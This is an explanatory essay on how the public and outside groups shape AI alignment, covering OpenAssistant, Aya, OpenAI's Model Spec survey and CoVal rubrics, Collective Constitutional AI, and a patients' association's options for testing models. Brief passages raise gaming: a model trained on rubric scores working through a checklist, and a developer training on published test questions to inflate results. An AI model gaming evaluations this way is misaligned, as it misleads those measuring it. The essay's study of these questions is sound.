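OpenAssistant was a 2023 attempt by LAION, a German non-profit, to build an open alternative to ChatGPT from volunteers' work. More than 13,500 people contributed through a website that anyone could join. One volunteer wrote a prompt, several others wrote replies as the assistant, and others continued from those replies, so each prompt grew into a tree of possible conversations. Volunteers also rated messages for quality and ranked alternative replies to the same message. The published collection contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 ratings.

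The organisers gave contributors written guidelines and filtered out text pasted from ChatGPT. They merged different volunteers' rankings of the same replies with a voting rule called ranked pairs. This rule compares every pair of replies by majority vote, then builds an order from the results, starting with the most lopsided and skipping any that contradict the order so far. In the earlier example with three answers to the job question, ranked pairs puts the balanced answer first because it beats each of the others by 60 to 40, whereas fitting a reward model to all the individual labels put the cautious answer first. The volunteers had no say in choosing the rule, though the organisers published it.

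Anyone could join, but in the project's survey of its contributors, 89% were men and the median age was 26. English and Spanish made up roughly 70% of the messages. A self-selected group of 13,500 can easily be less representative than 1,000 people a survey company has picked to match the population.

LAION trained several open assistants on the volunteers' work, as did other researchers. The makers of Guanaco, another 2023 model, trained it to imitate the replies that volunteers had ranked highest in a small part of the collection. The project finished in 2023, and newer systems have long since overtaken those models, but the data are still public.

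### Language communities

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, ran a project called Aya through its research arm. About 3,000 people in 119 countries wrote, corrected and rated prompts and answers in their own languages, producing about 204,000 pairs in 65 languages. In 2024 Cohere's researchers used these pairs to train Aya 101, an open model that covers 101 languages. They added far more translated and template-based text, and the researchers, not the contributors, decided the proportions.

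Aya's contributors mostly supplied answers for the model to imitate, not preference labels. This makes sense for a language that a model writes badly, because labellers would otherwise be choosing between poor responses. It may also have given the contributors more influence, if the imitation stage has the most effect on a model's values, as Bhatia and colleagues found.

*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) discusses other attempts to broaden who contributes. In one, paid native speakers of eight languages wrote harmful prompts, some about harms specific to their own region. Such contributors decide which dangers a developer tests and trains for, even if somebody else labels the responses. Another project worked with only 44 participants to identify a community's norms. Some projects published little about their participants beyond their native language, so it is hard to know whose idea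 of harm the data reflect.

Newer open collections rely more on paid participants than on volunteers. Examples include PRISM and Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues enlarged for its 2026 version. Paying people makes it easier to recruit a balanced group but gives them no more control. According to *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, participants in such projects provide input but have no power over the final model. Publishing the data partly makes up for this, because a group that dislikes how one developer used its labels can offer them to another.

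### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it in February 2025, partly in response to outside feedback, as the company explained in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). At the time, OpenAI was also running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people commented on model behaviour and proposed rules.

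OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a survey with a similar number of participants. They lived in 19 countries, and about a third were in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI wrote prompts on topics where reasonable people might disagree, such as political opinions or sexual content, and generated four responses to each. Three represented different views of how to answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. For each of 5 to 20 prompts, participants ranked the four responses, gave their reasons, and rated criteria that OpenAI had prepared. They could also add their own criteria. OpenAI did not show them the Model Spec.

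To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking read the document and rank the same responses. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure doesn't establish that the public endorses the Model Spec. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Its rankings might have matched the participants' nearly as often without the Model Spec. Running the same model without the document would show how much difference the text made.

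OpenAI then tried two ways of finding changes that would reduce the disagreements. In the automated version, a model analyzed the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether the ranking model agreed with people more often with that wording. In the other version, a researcher read the participants' answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. A researcher couldn't read the answers of a million people, but in this case the researcher noticed, for example, that participants in one conversation would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version had missed.

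OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, also taking into account safety policy, product plans and practical limits. It did not show participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges it may have misread what they wanted.

### What OpenAI adopted

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, gives the old and new wording of one change and OpenAI's stated reasons for not adopting two others.

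| What participants favoured | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, even about a specific politician, party or campaign | Adopted, as a clarification |
| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI had done more research and product work |

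The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content", but it was unclear whether a leaflet supporting a named candidate counted as general. Under the new wording, the model can write the leaflet if it addresses voters at large. The model still can't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or demographic group to manipulate them.

Participants did not persuade OpenAI to give up a position in any of these three cases. The change OpenAI adopted clarified an existing rule. On erotica, participants wanted something OpenAI had already said it intended to allow. They disagreed with OpenAI on tailored political content, but it kept its policy. OpenAI had warned that changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's order of priority would be less likely to succeed. In Coyne's terms, participants gave evidence while OpenAI kept authority.

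OpenAI had a reasonable case for overruling the participants on tailored content. Someone ranking four replies to a single request can judge whether that request seems harmless, but has no reason to think about a campaign that sends a different message to each of ten million voters. OpenAI could have explained this danger and asked the participants to rank the replies again. If most of them had still wanted the rule relaxed, overruling them would have been harder to justify.

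### From a document to a model

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the 12 September 2025 update to the Model Spec included several improvements based on the survey. OpenAI's entries for the updates of October 2025, December 2025 and 18 August 2026 do not credit the survey, though public comments could still have contributed to those versions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) mentions feedback forms and public criticism as regular sources of changes. Any employee can propose a change, and a group from several departments gives final approval.

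The survey did not necessarily change how a model behaves. OpenAI uses the Model Spec to guide training and testing, but describes it as a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models. Training can also fall short of the target or teach behaviour that contradicts it. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests that cover as much of the document as possible, and reported that newer models complied with it better than older ones. Part of the difference arose because the older models were tested against rules written after their release.

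The new political wording therefore probably had some influence, but OpenAI's account of the survey includes no test of that rule. A researcher could test it simply by asking models from before and after September 2025 for leaflets about named politicians and counting the refusals, though other changes to training between the two versions could explain a difference.

### Criteria from the public

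In January 2026 OpenAI published the criteria from the survey. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoVal* how they turned these criteria into rubrics. Unlike a ranking, a rubric gives OpenAI a record of why people liked a response, not just which one they liked.

For each prompt, participants rated six prepared criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own, but other participants didn't see those. The researchers used language models to remove entries that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory, such as a request to both be neutral and take a side. That left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

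The full version, CoVal-full, keeps all of these, including those that conflict. To score a response, the researchers add up

mean rating × (number of people who rated the criterion)^(1/4)

for every criterion that the response meets, and divide by the highest total that any response could reach. The fourth root gives extra weight to criteria that more people rated, but not much. If one participant writes a criterion and gives it +10, it adds 10 to the total. A prepared criterion that 16 people rated at +5 on average adds 5 × 2, which is also 10. One enthusiastic author therefore counts as much as 16 moderately favourable people.

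The condensed version, CoVal-core, has at most four criteria per prompt. A language model merged similar criteria and picked highly rated ones that did not conflict, and people reviewed the results. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full list is to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to explain the Islamic context. The condensed list includes neither, so someone who reads only that list won't know that participants disagreed.

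Another prompt comes from a parent who wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the condensed list, the assistant should keep a neutral tone without personal opinions, but it should also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Those two criteria arguably conflict, and many religious parents would reject the second, so the list suits parents who share the majority's view better than those who don't.

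### How well the criteria predict people's choices

The researchers tested the scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 people. Of these, 685 had taken part in the original survey, and 297 were new participants from 31 countries. Each person ranked three responses per prompt: the original favourite, a version that a language model had rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten to be clearer and more helpful in general.

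When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. This held for both versions of CoVal and for old and new participants. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings for each prompt, the scores matched the averaged order for about 75% of the pairs.

These two figures are compatible. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every pair, and the scores match the majority's choice 75% of the time. The scores would then match a randomly chosen person's choice 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of the time. Even a perfect predictor of the majority would only reach 70%. A figure just above 60% is better than it looks, although a developer that used the scores to decide close cases would often be wrong. Scores that were further apart predicted people's choices better.

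The test was also easier than the task a developer would want the rubrics for. All three responses were based on the same popular answer, so people were mostly judging whether additions based on the criteria had improved it. The four responses in the original survey took different points of view. For those, the scores matched people's rankings on only 61% of pairs with CoVal-full and 58% with CoVal-core, even though the same people had written the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of responses are not directly comparable. Still, the criteria seem better for identifying a fuller answer than for predicting which side of a disagreement people will take.

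OpenAI used CoVal to compare five versions of its GPT-5 models. On average, they met at least two of the four condensed criteria. A version that complies more readily with harmful requests scored lowest, and models that reason before answering scored higher than their chat counterparts. In the parent's case, the reasoning model gained points for telling the parent to express unconditional love and supplying a short script. Its answer was also much longer, which gave it more chances to meet each criterion. The researchers warn that a model trained on these scores might learn to work through a checklist.

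The published study does not report training any model on CoVal. It describes the dataset mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research, and invites others to use the method with different prompts and populations. So far, the participants' criteria have been used to measure OpenAI's models, and their rankings and written reasons have led to changes in some of the rules for those models.

### When principles produce the labels

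When an AI judge supplies the preference labels, people can influence them by proposing principles, which make up a large part of the judge's instructions. In Constitutional AI, the judge chooses which of two responses better fits a principle, and that choice becomes the label. People who propose principles aren't labelers in the ordinary sense, because they never compare two responses.

In the job question, a principle about helping people reach their own decisions would probably lead the judge to pick response A, which gives reasons for and against. A principle about protecting users from harm might lead it to pick B, which advises silence. Suppose the developer draws one principle at random for each comparison, and 60% of the principles that apply to the question favour A. About 60% of the labels would then favour A, and ideal training on them could produce an assistant that gives A 98%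 of the time. The choice of principles therefore affects the labels in much the same way as the choice of labellers.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that the public can understand and debate a written list of principles much more easily than the "opaque choices" of crowdworkers. That is true of the list, but less true of the labels that models produce using it, since two models could apply the same principle differently.

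People who write principles give up some control. A labeller can reject a response they find cold, while someone who writes a principle relies on the AI judge to detect this. The judge's interpretation of words like "harm" or "respect" comes from its own training, which may have included other people's labels. Principles therefore replace much of what human labellers did, but not all of it.

### Collective Constitutional AI

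In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public participation in technology, asked members of the public to write a list of principles for a language model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting model in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They believe it was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

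A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the country's population in age, gender, income and region, but could not match them by race. The researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people had given poor data in a pilot.

Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass. The researchers started them off with 21 statements, seven of which came directly from the principles Anthropic was already using. Participants had to cast 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before they could add statements of their own. In total, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which is about 38 votes each. (The paper's average of 34 per person appears to be the average per statement.)

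The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything that training on principles could not achieve. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", for instance, because the model had no way to report anything. They reworded unclear statements where they could. About a quarter of the statements, 275, remained.

To choose among them, the researchers sorted participants into groups by how they had voted. The method produced two groups. They then gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus:

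score = (share of group 1 who agree) × (share of group 2 who agree)

They broke the statements down into separate ideas and took the highest-scoring ones until they had 95, the number in Anthropic's own list. Keeping the lists similar in size made it more likely that the existing training method would work. The lowest score to make the list was 0.723, which a statement gets if 85% of each group agrees with it.

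*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, since principles that most participants support would govern. The objection doesn't account for the multiplication. Suppose group 1 has 80% of the participants and group 2 has 20%.

| Agreement in group 1 | Agreement in group 2 | Overall agreement | Score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 90% | 0.67 | No |
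| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |

The statement with more support overall loses because the smaller group likes it less. But the rule only protects minorities that vote differently enough to form their own group. Suppose a principle would harm 5% of the people in each group, and they are the only ones who vote against it. It would score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and easily make the list. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises a valid concern about people in that position.

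Chance also affected which statements made the list. The 275 remaining statements received at most about 139 votes each on average. With 70 votes from each group and 85% agreement, the score has a standard error of about 0.05. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were close enough to the cut-off that a different sample of Americans could have changed whether they made the list.

The Collective Intelligence Project had more influence here than outsiders usually have. According to Huang and colleagues, two of its members ran the public vote and worked with two Anthropic employees to turn the statements into principles. Anthropic's staff trained and tested the models. The participants voted, but they did not decide what counted as irrelevant, how many ideas to keep or what to do with the model.

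### What the public's principles changed

Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and, for comparison, another on its own. The two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories of BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions about people. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer.

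This is good evidence that an AI developer can train a usable model on principles from the public, but weaker evidence that the public's model is fairer because the public wrote its principles, since an employee who wrote the same sentences would presumably have got the same model. The comparison also involved only one model for each list of principles. Training several on each list would show how much models differ even when trained on the same principles.

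The tests also don't measure whether the model behaves as the participants wanted, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of this. They could have shown the participants pairs of answers from the two models, without saying which was which, and asked which answer better fitted the principles they had voted for.

The participants wrote rules for a general chatbot, and these may not suit every use. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that a model's rules should fit its social role. For example, a tutor should follow the professional ethics of teaching, and a mediator should be impartial. On this view, teachers and pupils should have more say over a tutoring assistant than a national sample. They could also write more specific rules, because they would know what the assistant was for.

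### Public input in released models

OpenAI funded further experiments in public decision-making about model behaviour through its Democratic Inputs to AI grant programme. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey covering AI governance, reports that these experiments ran into shifting public opinion, bias in who took part, and difficulty combining views on divisive subjects. It concludes that developers have explored public participation in alignment but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted it.

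When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said in its documentation that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from Collective Constitutional AI. This is an unusually clear link between a public vote and a commercial model, but a small one. If training drew at random from 50 principles, a single principle would determine 2% of the labels, and few of those comparisons would involve disability. Anthropic chose which of the public's ideas to use, and its documentation does not report how much the model's behaviour changed.

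In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document that explains the company's reasoning rather than a list of short rules. Anthropic's staff wrote it with comments from outside experts. Consulting experts can improve a document but doesn't give the public a vote. The new format also makes the 2023 method harder to reuse. People can vote on a sentence in a few seconds, but a winning sentence may not fit into a connected argument. If they vote on the whole document, they can't accept one part and reject another. Participants could instead vote on how the model should handle particular hard cases, and Anthropic could then explain where it had followed the result.

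Apertus is a publicly funded model that two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Its developers drew up a charter of principles for contested subjects, based on Swiss values such as neutrality and consensus. Public funding does not by itself give citizens a say in such a charter, but the developers published the model along with its training data and methods. A Swiss patients' association that disagreed with the charter could therefore rewrite it and, with enough money and expertise, train its own version. It would still have to persuade the developers to change the official model.

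## How an outside group can make its contribution count

Suppose a patients' association finds that AI models give poor answers to questions about its members' illness. It could ask members to label answers for a developer, publish a test that exposes the mistakes, or adapt a model on its own. Each option lets the association make some of the decisions and leaves the rest to somebody else.

### Degrees of influence

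| What the association does | What it decides | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies labels | Which of two answers patients prefer | Choose the prompts, and outnumber the patients with other labels |
| Chooses the prompts | Which situations the labels cover | Decide who labels the answers |
| Writes the criteria | What a good answer contains | Make the criteria count for very little |
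| Sets the weight of the results | How much patients' views count against other goals | Abandon the project |
| Checks the trained model | Whether outsiders find out if the answers improved | Ignore the findings |

The weight a developer gives a group's labels can matter more than the number of people in the group who take part. Suppose patients prefer short answers about treatment 60% of the time, but the developer's other labellers prefer them only 45% of the time. If patients supply 1% of the labels on such questions, the pooled preference for short answers is still about 45%, and the reward model scores long answers higher. Patients' labels would need a third of the total weight to bring that figure to 50%.

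The association can check any public model without permission. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 282 questions that patients and carers had put to the helpline of the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network (PanCAN), a US non-profit. Four of the researchers work for PanCAN.

### General-purpose models and particular sectors

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reviews attempts to involve outsiders in general-purpose models, using a scale that runs from consultation through inclusion and collaboration to ownership. It places RLHF at the bottom because the developer sets the goals and labellers can do little more than rank outputs. Collective Constitutional AI did better in some respects, but its participants had no say in whether or how anyone would use the model.

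The researchers call this limit a "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it. A few companies control the models and have little incentive to share that control, especially if they aren't liable for harm. Local knowledge is also hard to apply to a model meant for every purpose. For example, a teacher can say a lot about the risks of a tutoring tool in her own classroom, but less about whether models in general should put respect above clarity.

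Suresh and colleagues therefore propose two layers on top of the general model. For each sector, bodies such as charities, unions or local governments would maintain shared data, adapted models and audits. For each application, the people affected would help decide whether and how to use a tool. In their clinical example, patients' organisations pool recordings of different accents and dialects to improve a speech-recognition model that writes medical notes, so no clinic has to collect all the data alone. These organisations also list the risks auditors should look for. Each hospital then decides with its patients whether to adopt the tool.

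This example is hypothetical, though the researchers discussed it with an expert. Their point about local knowledge also seems weaker for an illness than for abstract principles, because general-purpose models answer specific questions about pancreatic cancer and patients can judge those answers from experience. The lack of incentives is harder to overcome.

Newer projects show that outsiders can do substantial work within one sector. Lalani, Hadfield and colleagues (2025) worked with civil-society groups to develop Samiksha, a method of testing models in India. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, the method starts from the communities' criteria instead of the researchers'. Karya, another partner, reports that the project collected over 20,000 real queries. In Britain, a ten-person panel that included people with experience of therapy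 guided the design of *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle mental-health conversations.

But these projects, like PanCanBench, produce tests, and a test improves a model only if a developer acts on it. They are stronger evidence that participation is practical at this level than that it has a greater effect there. OpenAI's 2025 survey is modest evidence against the second claim, since it led to changes in some of the rules for general-purpose models.

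### What gets in the way inside companies

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023) reports on interviews with three outside experts and nine people who worked on public participation in commercial AI labs. The practitioners lacked time and money, and often worked apart from the teams that built products. Some worried so much about exploiting communities that they wondered whether doing nothing would be better. They also saw little commercial reward for the work, or for telling other companies what they had learned.

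One practitioner said that outside experts usually signed non-disclosure agreements and that their work became the company's property. One of the experts called most consultation by technology companies "window dressing". Interviewees also doubted that participation could work well for a model with no specific use, which supports Suresh and colleagues' argument.

The twelve interviews, held in 2022 and early 2023, can identify obstacles but can't show how common they are. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) provides newer and broader evidence from a survey of 130 people who develop AI.

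| Group | Developers who said their system affected it | Developers who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 28% | 4% |
| People affected who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |

By comparison, 58% had involved typical users and 23% had involved subject experts. The most common methods were prototype and usability testing, which usually happen after the company has decided what the product is for. The researchers also interviewed ten developers, none of whom had worked with the people a system would affect to decide its purpose. Most of the 130 people surveyed were recruited through Prolific, and they worked on many kinds of AI, so the figures may not apply to the largest laboratories.

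For the association, this suggests approaching a company early in its development of a health product. The association will probably have more success presenting itself as an expert on that product's users than as a representative of the public. Legal risk may also help its case. Only 28% of those surveyed said they involved outsiders to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked it as their second most important reason.

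### Choosing the prompts

PanCAN gave Zhao and colleagues real questions from its helpline, after its staff removed identifying details. The largest category, 28% of the questions, was supportive and palliative care. Zhao and colleagues found only one conversation directly about pancreatic cancer in HealthBench, a widely used medical test, so a model could do well on it while failing these patients.

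Helpline callers may not be typical, so the association should also collect questions from people who have never called. It needs some questions with a correct answer and some whose answer depends on what the patient wants. One PanCAN caller, for example, asked how to decide whether a relative should stop treatment and focus on quality of life.

Models give different default advice on such decisions. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) compared four models on 22 cases drawn from medical records. GPT-5.2's recommendations scored 4.0 for aggressiveness in cardiology and 3.0 in oncology, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scored 2.0 in both. Every model acknowledged the patient's values whenever the patient stated them, but some changed their recommendations more than others. The association could therefore write each question twice, once from a patient who wants every possible treatment and once from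 a patient who dreads side effects, and see whether the advice changes.

### Who should answer which question

The association could follow Coyne's advice to use different labellers for different kinds of judgement. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, an observational study in Lagos, used separate panels of four clinical experts and eight non-clinicians. The association could ask clinicians "Is anything in this answer wrong or unsafe?" and patients "Which answer would you rather have received?", with a "no preference" option.

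The same division works for criteria. In PanCanBench, doctors training in oncology wrote all 3,130 criteria, about 11 per question. For a question about high-dose vitamin C, a response earned 10 points for advising the patient to consult an oncologist and 1 point for mentioning possible toxicities. As with CoVal, longer answers had more chances to earn points, and Claude models came last among the commercial models mainly because their answers were short.

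Patients could write the criteria for an answer's length, tone and what should come first. *Revolutionizing inflammatory bowel disease healthcare communication* found that patients rated specialists' answers about treatment above ChatGPT's, and their comments suggested they liked the specialists' brevity and focus. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), people with mental health disorders said long blocks of text were overwhelming, especially when they were anxious or had ADHD. If only doctors write the criteria, a model could learn to give answers that are medically complete but hard to read.

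### How many people to recruit

Suppose the association wants to know how often patients prefer a short answer to a full one. It expects about 60% and wants a 95% margin of error of 5 percentage points. If every label is independent, it needs

0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 370 labels

Asking fewer people for 20 labels each would be cheaper, but someone who likes short answers will tend to choose them repeatedly. If labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the association needs 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many labels, or about 1,070 instead of 370.

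| Labels per person | Labels needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370 | 370 |
| 5 | 520 | 104 |
| 20 | 1,070 | 54 |
| 50 | 2,180 | 44 |

If each person gives 50 labels instead of 20, the total work doubles and the association needs only ten fewer people. Labels on the same question also tend to resemble each other, so the association should spread them over many questions. The result is an average across those questions. To learn what patients think of one particular pair of answers with the same precision, the association would need about 370 people to judge that pair.

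*Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* reports 270 responses from 54 people, with 70% of responses favoring an explanation written by AI. If the responses are treated as independent, the margin of error is 5.5 percentage points. A correlation of 0.1 between responses from the same person would raise it to 6.5. The researchers also ran a test on each person's average score, so that each person counted only once.

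Small groups need separate planning. If 5% of patients need an interpreter, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 50 of them, and a 60% result for that group has a margin of error of 14 points. The same margin applies in *Comparison of artificial intelligence-generated and physician-generated patient education materials*, where 30 of 50 patients with early diabetic kidney disease thought AI-written material was as good as a physician's or better. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

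The association should therefore oversample the group. If it recruits 370 people who need an interpreter and 630 who don't, and each gives one label, the group's margin of error falls from 14 points to 5. The association must then weight the group back down to 5% in the overall result, which raises the overall margin only from 3.0 points to 3.6.

Recruiting more people doesn't correct a biased way of finding them. *How Is Equity‐Based Co‐Creation Enacted in Health and Social Services?* (2026) warns that projects with patients tend to attract people who are already well connected in health care and research. Recruiting through clinics and paying for interpreters and travel would reach people without those connections.

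### Piloting and labelling

A pilot with 20 or 30 people would show whether they understand the question, how often they have no preference and how long each label takes. It would also give a rough estimate of the correlation, which is a guess until then. If the correlation is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the association would need about 1,770 labels from 89 people.

Criteria need a pilot too. Zhao and colleagues had two AI models score the same answers using each draft set of criteria, and revised any set for which the two models' scores differed by more than 20 points out of 100. One draft criterion read "High-dose vitamin C has not been proven to improve outcomes". One answer didn't recommend vitamin C but never said it was unproven, and one model gave it 0 points while the other gave it 10. The revised criterion required the answer to say explicitly that vitamin C was unproven.

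At five minutes each, 1,080 labels from 54 people would take 90 hours and cost $1,800 at $20 an hour. That many labels are enough to measure a preference but, based on Gao and colleagues' results, probably too few to train a reward model. A small group's labels may therefore be more useful as a test, or as evidence for changing a rule, than as training data.

### Keeping disagreement visible

Patients with the same illness can want different things. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, 64.9% of patients asking about weight-loss surgery preferred the model's answers and 18.5% preferred the physicians'. Women rated the model's answers higher for empathy than men did (4.1 vs. 3.9), while men rated the physicians' answers higher than women did (3.3 vs. 3.1). Less educated patients also rated the physicians' answers higher for empathy than more educated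 patients did.

These differences are small, but an association whose volunteers are mostly women with degrees would slightly overstate how much its members like answers from AI. It should give the developer every label, not just the majority's choice, along with broad information about who gave each one. If newly diagnosed patients want short answers and long-term patients want detail, the model could ask users which they would like.

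### Publishing the results

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* argues that communities need tools to test models for their own purposes, and gives the example of domestic-violence support networks in Mexico. The organization has a stake in this idea because it is building Weval, a public platform where groups can publish such tests. Zhao and colleagues put their criteria and code online, so any developer can use them and any critic can check them.

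If an association publishes every question in its test, a developer can train a model on them. An association with 282 questions could publish 200 and keep 82 private. If a new model improves on the published questions but not on the private ones, it was probably trained on the published ones. The association should also publish how it recruited people, what it asked them and who paid for the work.

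### Finding a developer or adapting a model

A developer is more likely to respond to a list of specific mistakes than to a general complaint. Before handing over any labels, the association should ask for a written agreement that covers how the developer will use them, when it will report back, and whether the association may publish its own findings. A non-disclosure agreement of the kind described to the Ada Lovelace Institute could prevent the association from saying that nothing had changed.

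Otherwise, it can adapt an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that some methods change only a subset of the parameters, so a small group doesn't need enormous computing resources. The data are harder to get right. According to *One Patient, Many Contexts* (2025), fine-tuning needs carefully prepared data, and it can fit a model too narrowly to one task and make it worse at others.

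*Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026) reports that a model adapted for questions about maternal health in African settings scored 4.9% higher than the original, while one adapted for questions about vaccination scored 5.2% lower. Clinicians had prepared about 32% of the maternal-health data. The vaccination data included nothing from clinicians or other experts, and about 89% came from web pages processed with a language model. The researchers think this was a notable factor in the different results, but the subjects also differed, so comparing the two models can't confirm it. Clinicians had no significant overall preference between the adapted vaccination model and the original.

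An association that adapts a model may also be responsible for harm the model causes. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has resolved who should answer for harm when one organisation builds on another's model. A small charity may therefore reasonably decide to test models but not adapt them.

### Testing the outcome

The association needs a blind comparison to find out whether patients prefer the new model. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants typed a prompt, saw one response from each of four models under names such as "Model A", and ranked them. The models included an original and a version of it trained on the preferences in PRISM. The association could do the same with new questions and with patients who had not supplied labels.

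The group would need a larger sample to detect a small improvement. If patients prefer the new model 55% of the time, the group needs about 780 independent labels to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If each person provides 20 labels, and labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the group needs about 2,270 labels from 114 people.

Commercial developers often withdraw old models, so the association should save the current model's answers before it contacts the developer. It should also compare old and new answers about a different illness, because the developer may have improved its medical answers generally. Suppose patients prefer the new answers 62% of the time for the association's illness and 58% of the time for the other illness. Only the 4-point difference could be due to the association, and with 370 independent labels for each illness, that difference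 has a margin of error of 7 points, so it could also be due to chance.

Clinicians should count factual errors separately from scores on the criteria, because the two measures can diverge. In PanCanBench, OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced, had the highest score on the criteria, 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than OpenAI's other models. An AI judge can help with the volume of grading. When GPT-5 and two doctors applied criteria that doctors had written, GPT-5 agreed with the two doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. When GPT-5 wrote the criteria itself, average scores rose by 17.9 points, although the ranking of the models barely changed.

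Once the association has a baseline, it can repeat the test with a fresh panel every year to detect drift.

### Hazards and replies

Volunteers may be more active, angrier or better informed than most patients. That would make their responses unreliable for estimating percentages, but they can still find mistakes, because whether an answer is dangerous doesn't depend on who reports it. The association can ask activists to suggest questions and criteria, and use a recruited sample to measure preferences. Open participation also invites organised manipulation, so the association should verify who is taking part and keep open submissions separate from its recruited sample.

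The work can also burden people who are already ill. At five minutes a label, 20 labels take an hour and 40 minutes, some of it spent reading about a poor prognosis. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) reports that data workers feel exploited and that people who run participation projects feel their efforts are hollow. The association should pay participants, let them skip questions and ask for no more labels than it needs.

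Privacy is particularly hard to protect when an illness is rare. A published record that gives someone's age, region and year of diagnosis may identify them even without a name. Broad categories reduce the risk but make it harder to study small groups. Some questions are too distinctive to publish.

The most common disappointment may be a consultation that changes nothing. One interviewee told Kallina and colleagues about pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", and an expert told the Ada Lovelace Institute that companies had treated the expert's presence in a meeting as approval. Taking part is still sometimes worthwhile, because even a developer that promises nothing may fix an obvious error. But the association should state publicly that taking part is not an endorsement, and be prepared to leave.

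### Legal rights

The EU's AI Act mentions "the promotion of stakeholders' participation" in a chapter on voluntary codes of conduct. The passage encourages companies to involve people like the association's members but gives those people no right to take part. Kallina and colleagues quote it as an example of general wording that leaves companies to look elsewhere for practical guidance.

Data protection law can help labellers obtain records about themselves, as workers did for the study of data work in Africa. That right belongs to the labellers, so it doesn't entitle a patients' association to learn who judged an assistant's medical answers. Laws differ between countries, so the association would need local legal advice before relying on a right to participate or to obtain information.

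The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that governments could require a minimum level of public participation in the AI systems they buy. A health service buying an AI medical assistant could set that condition and also require the developer to disclose who labelled the assistant's answers.
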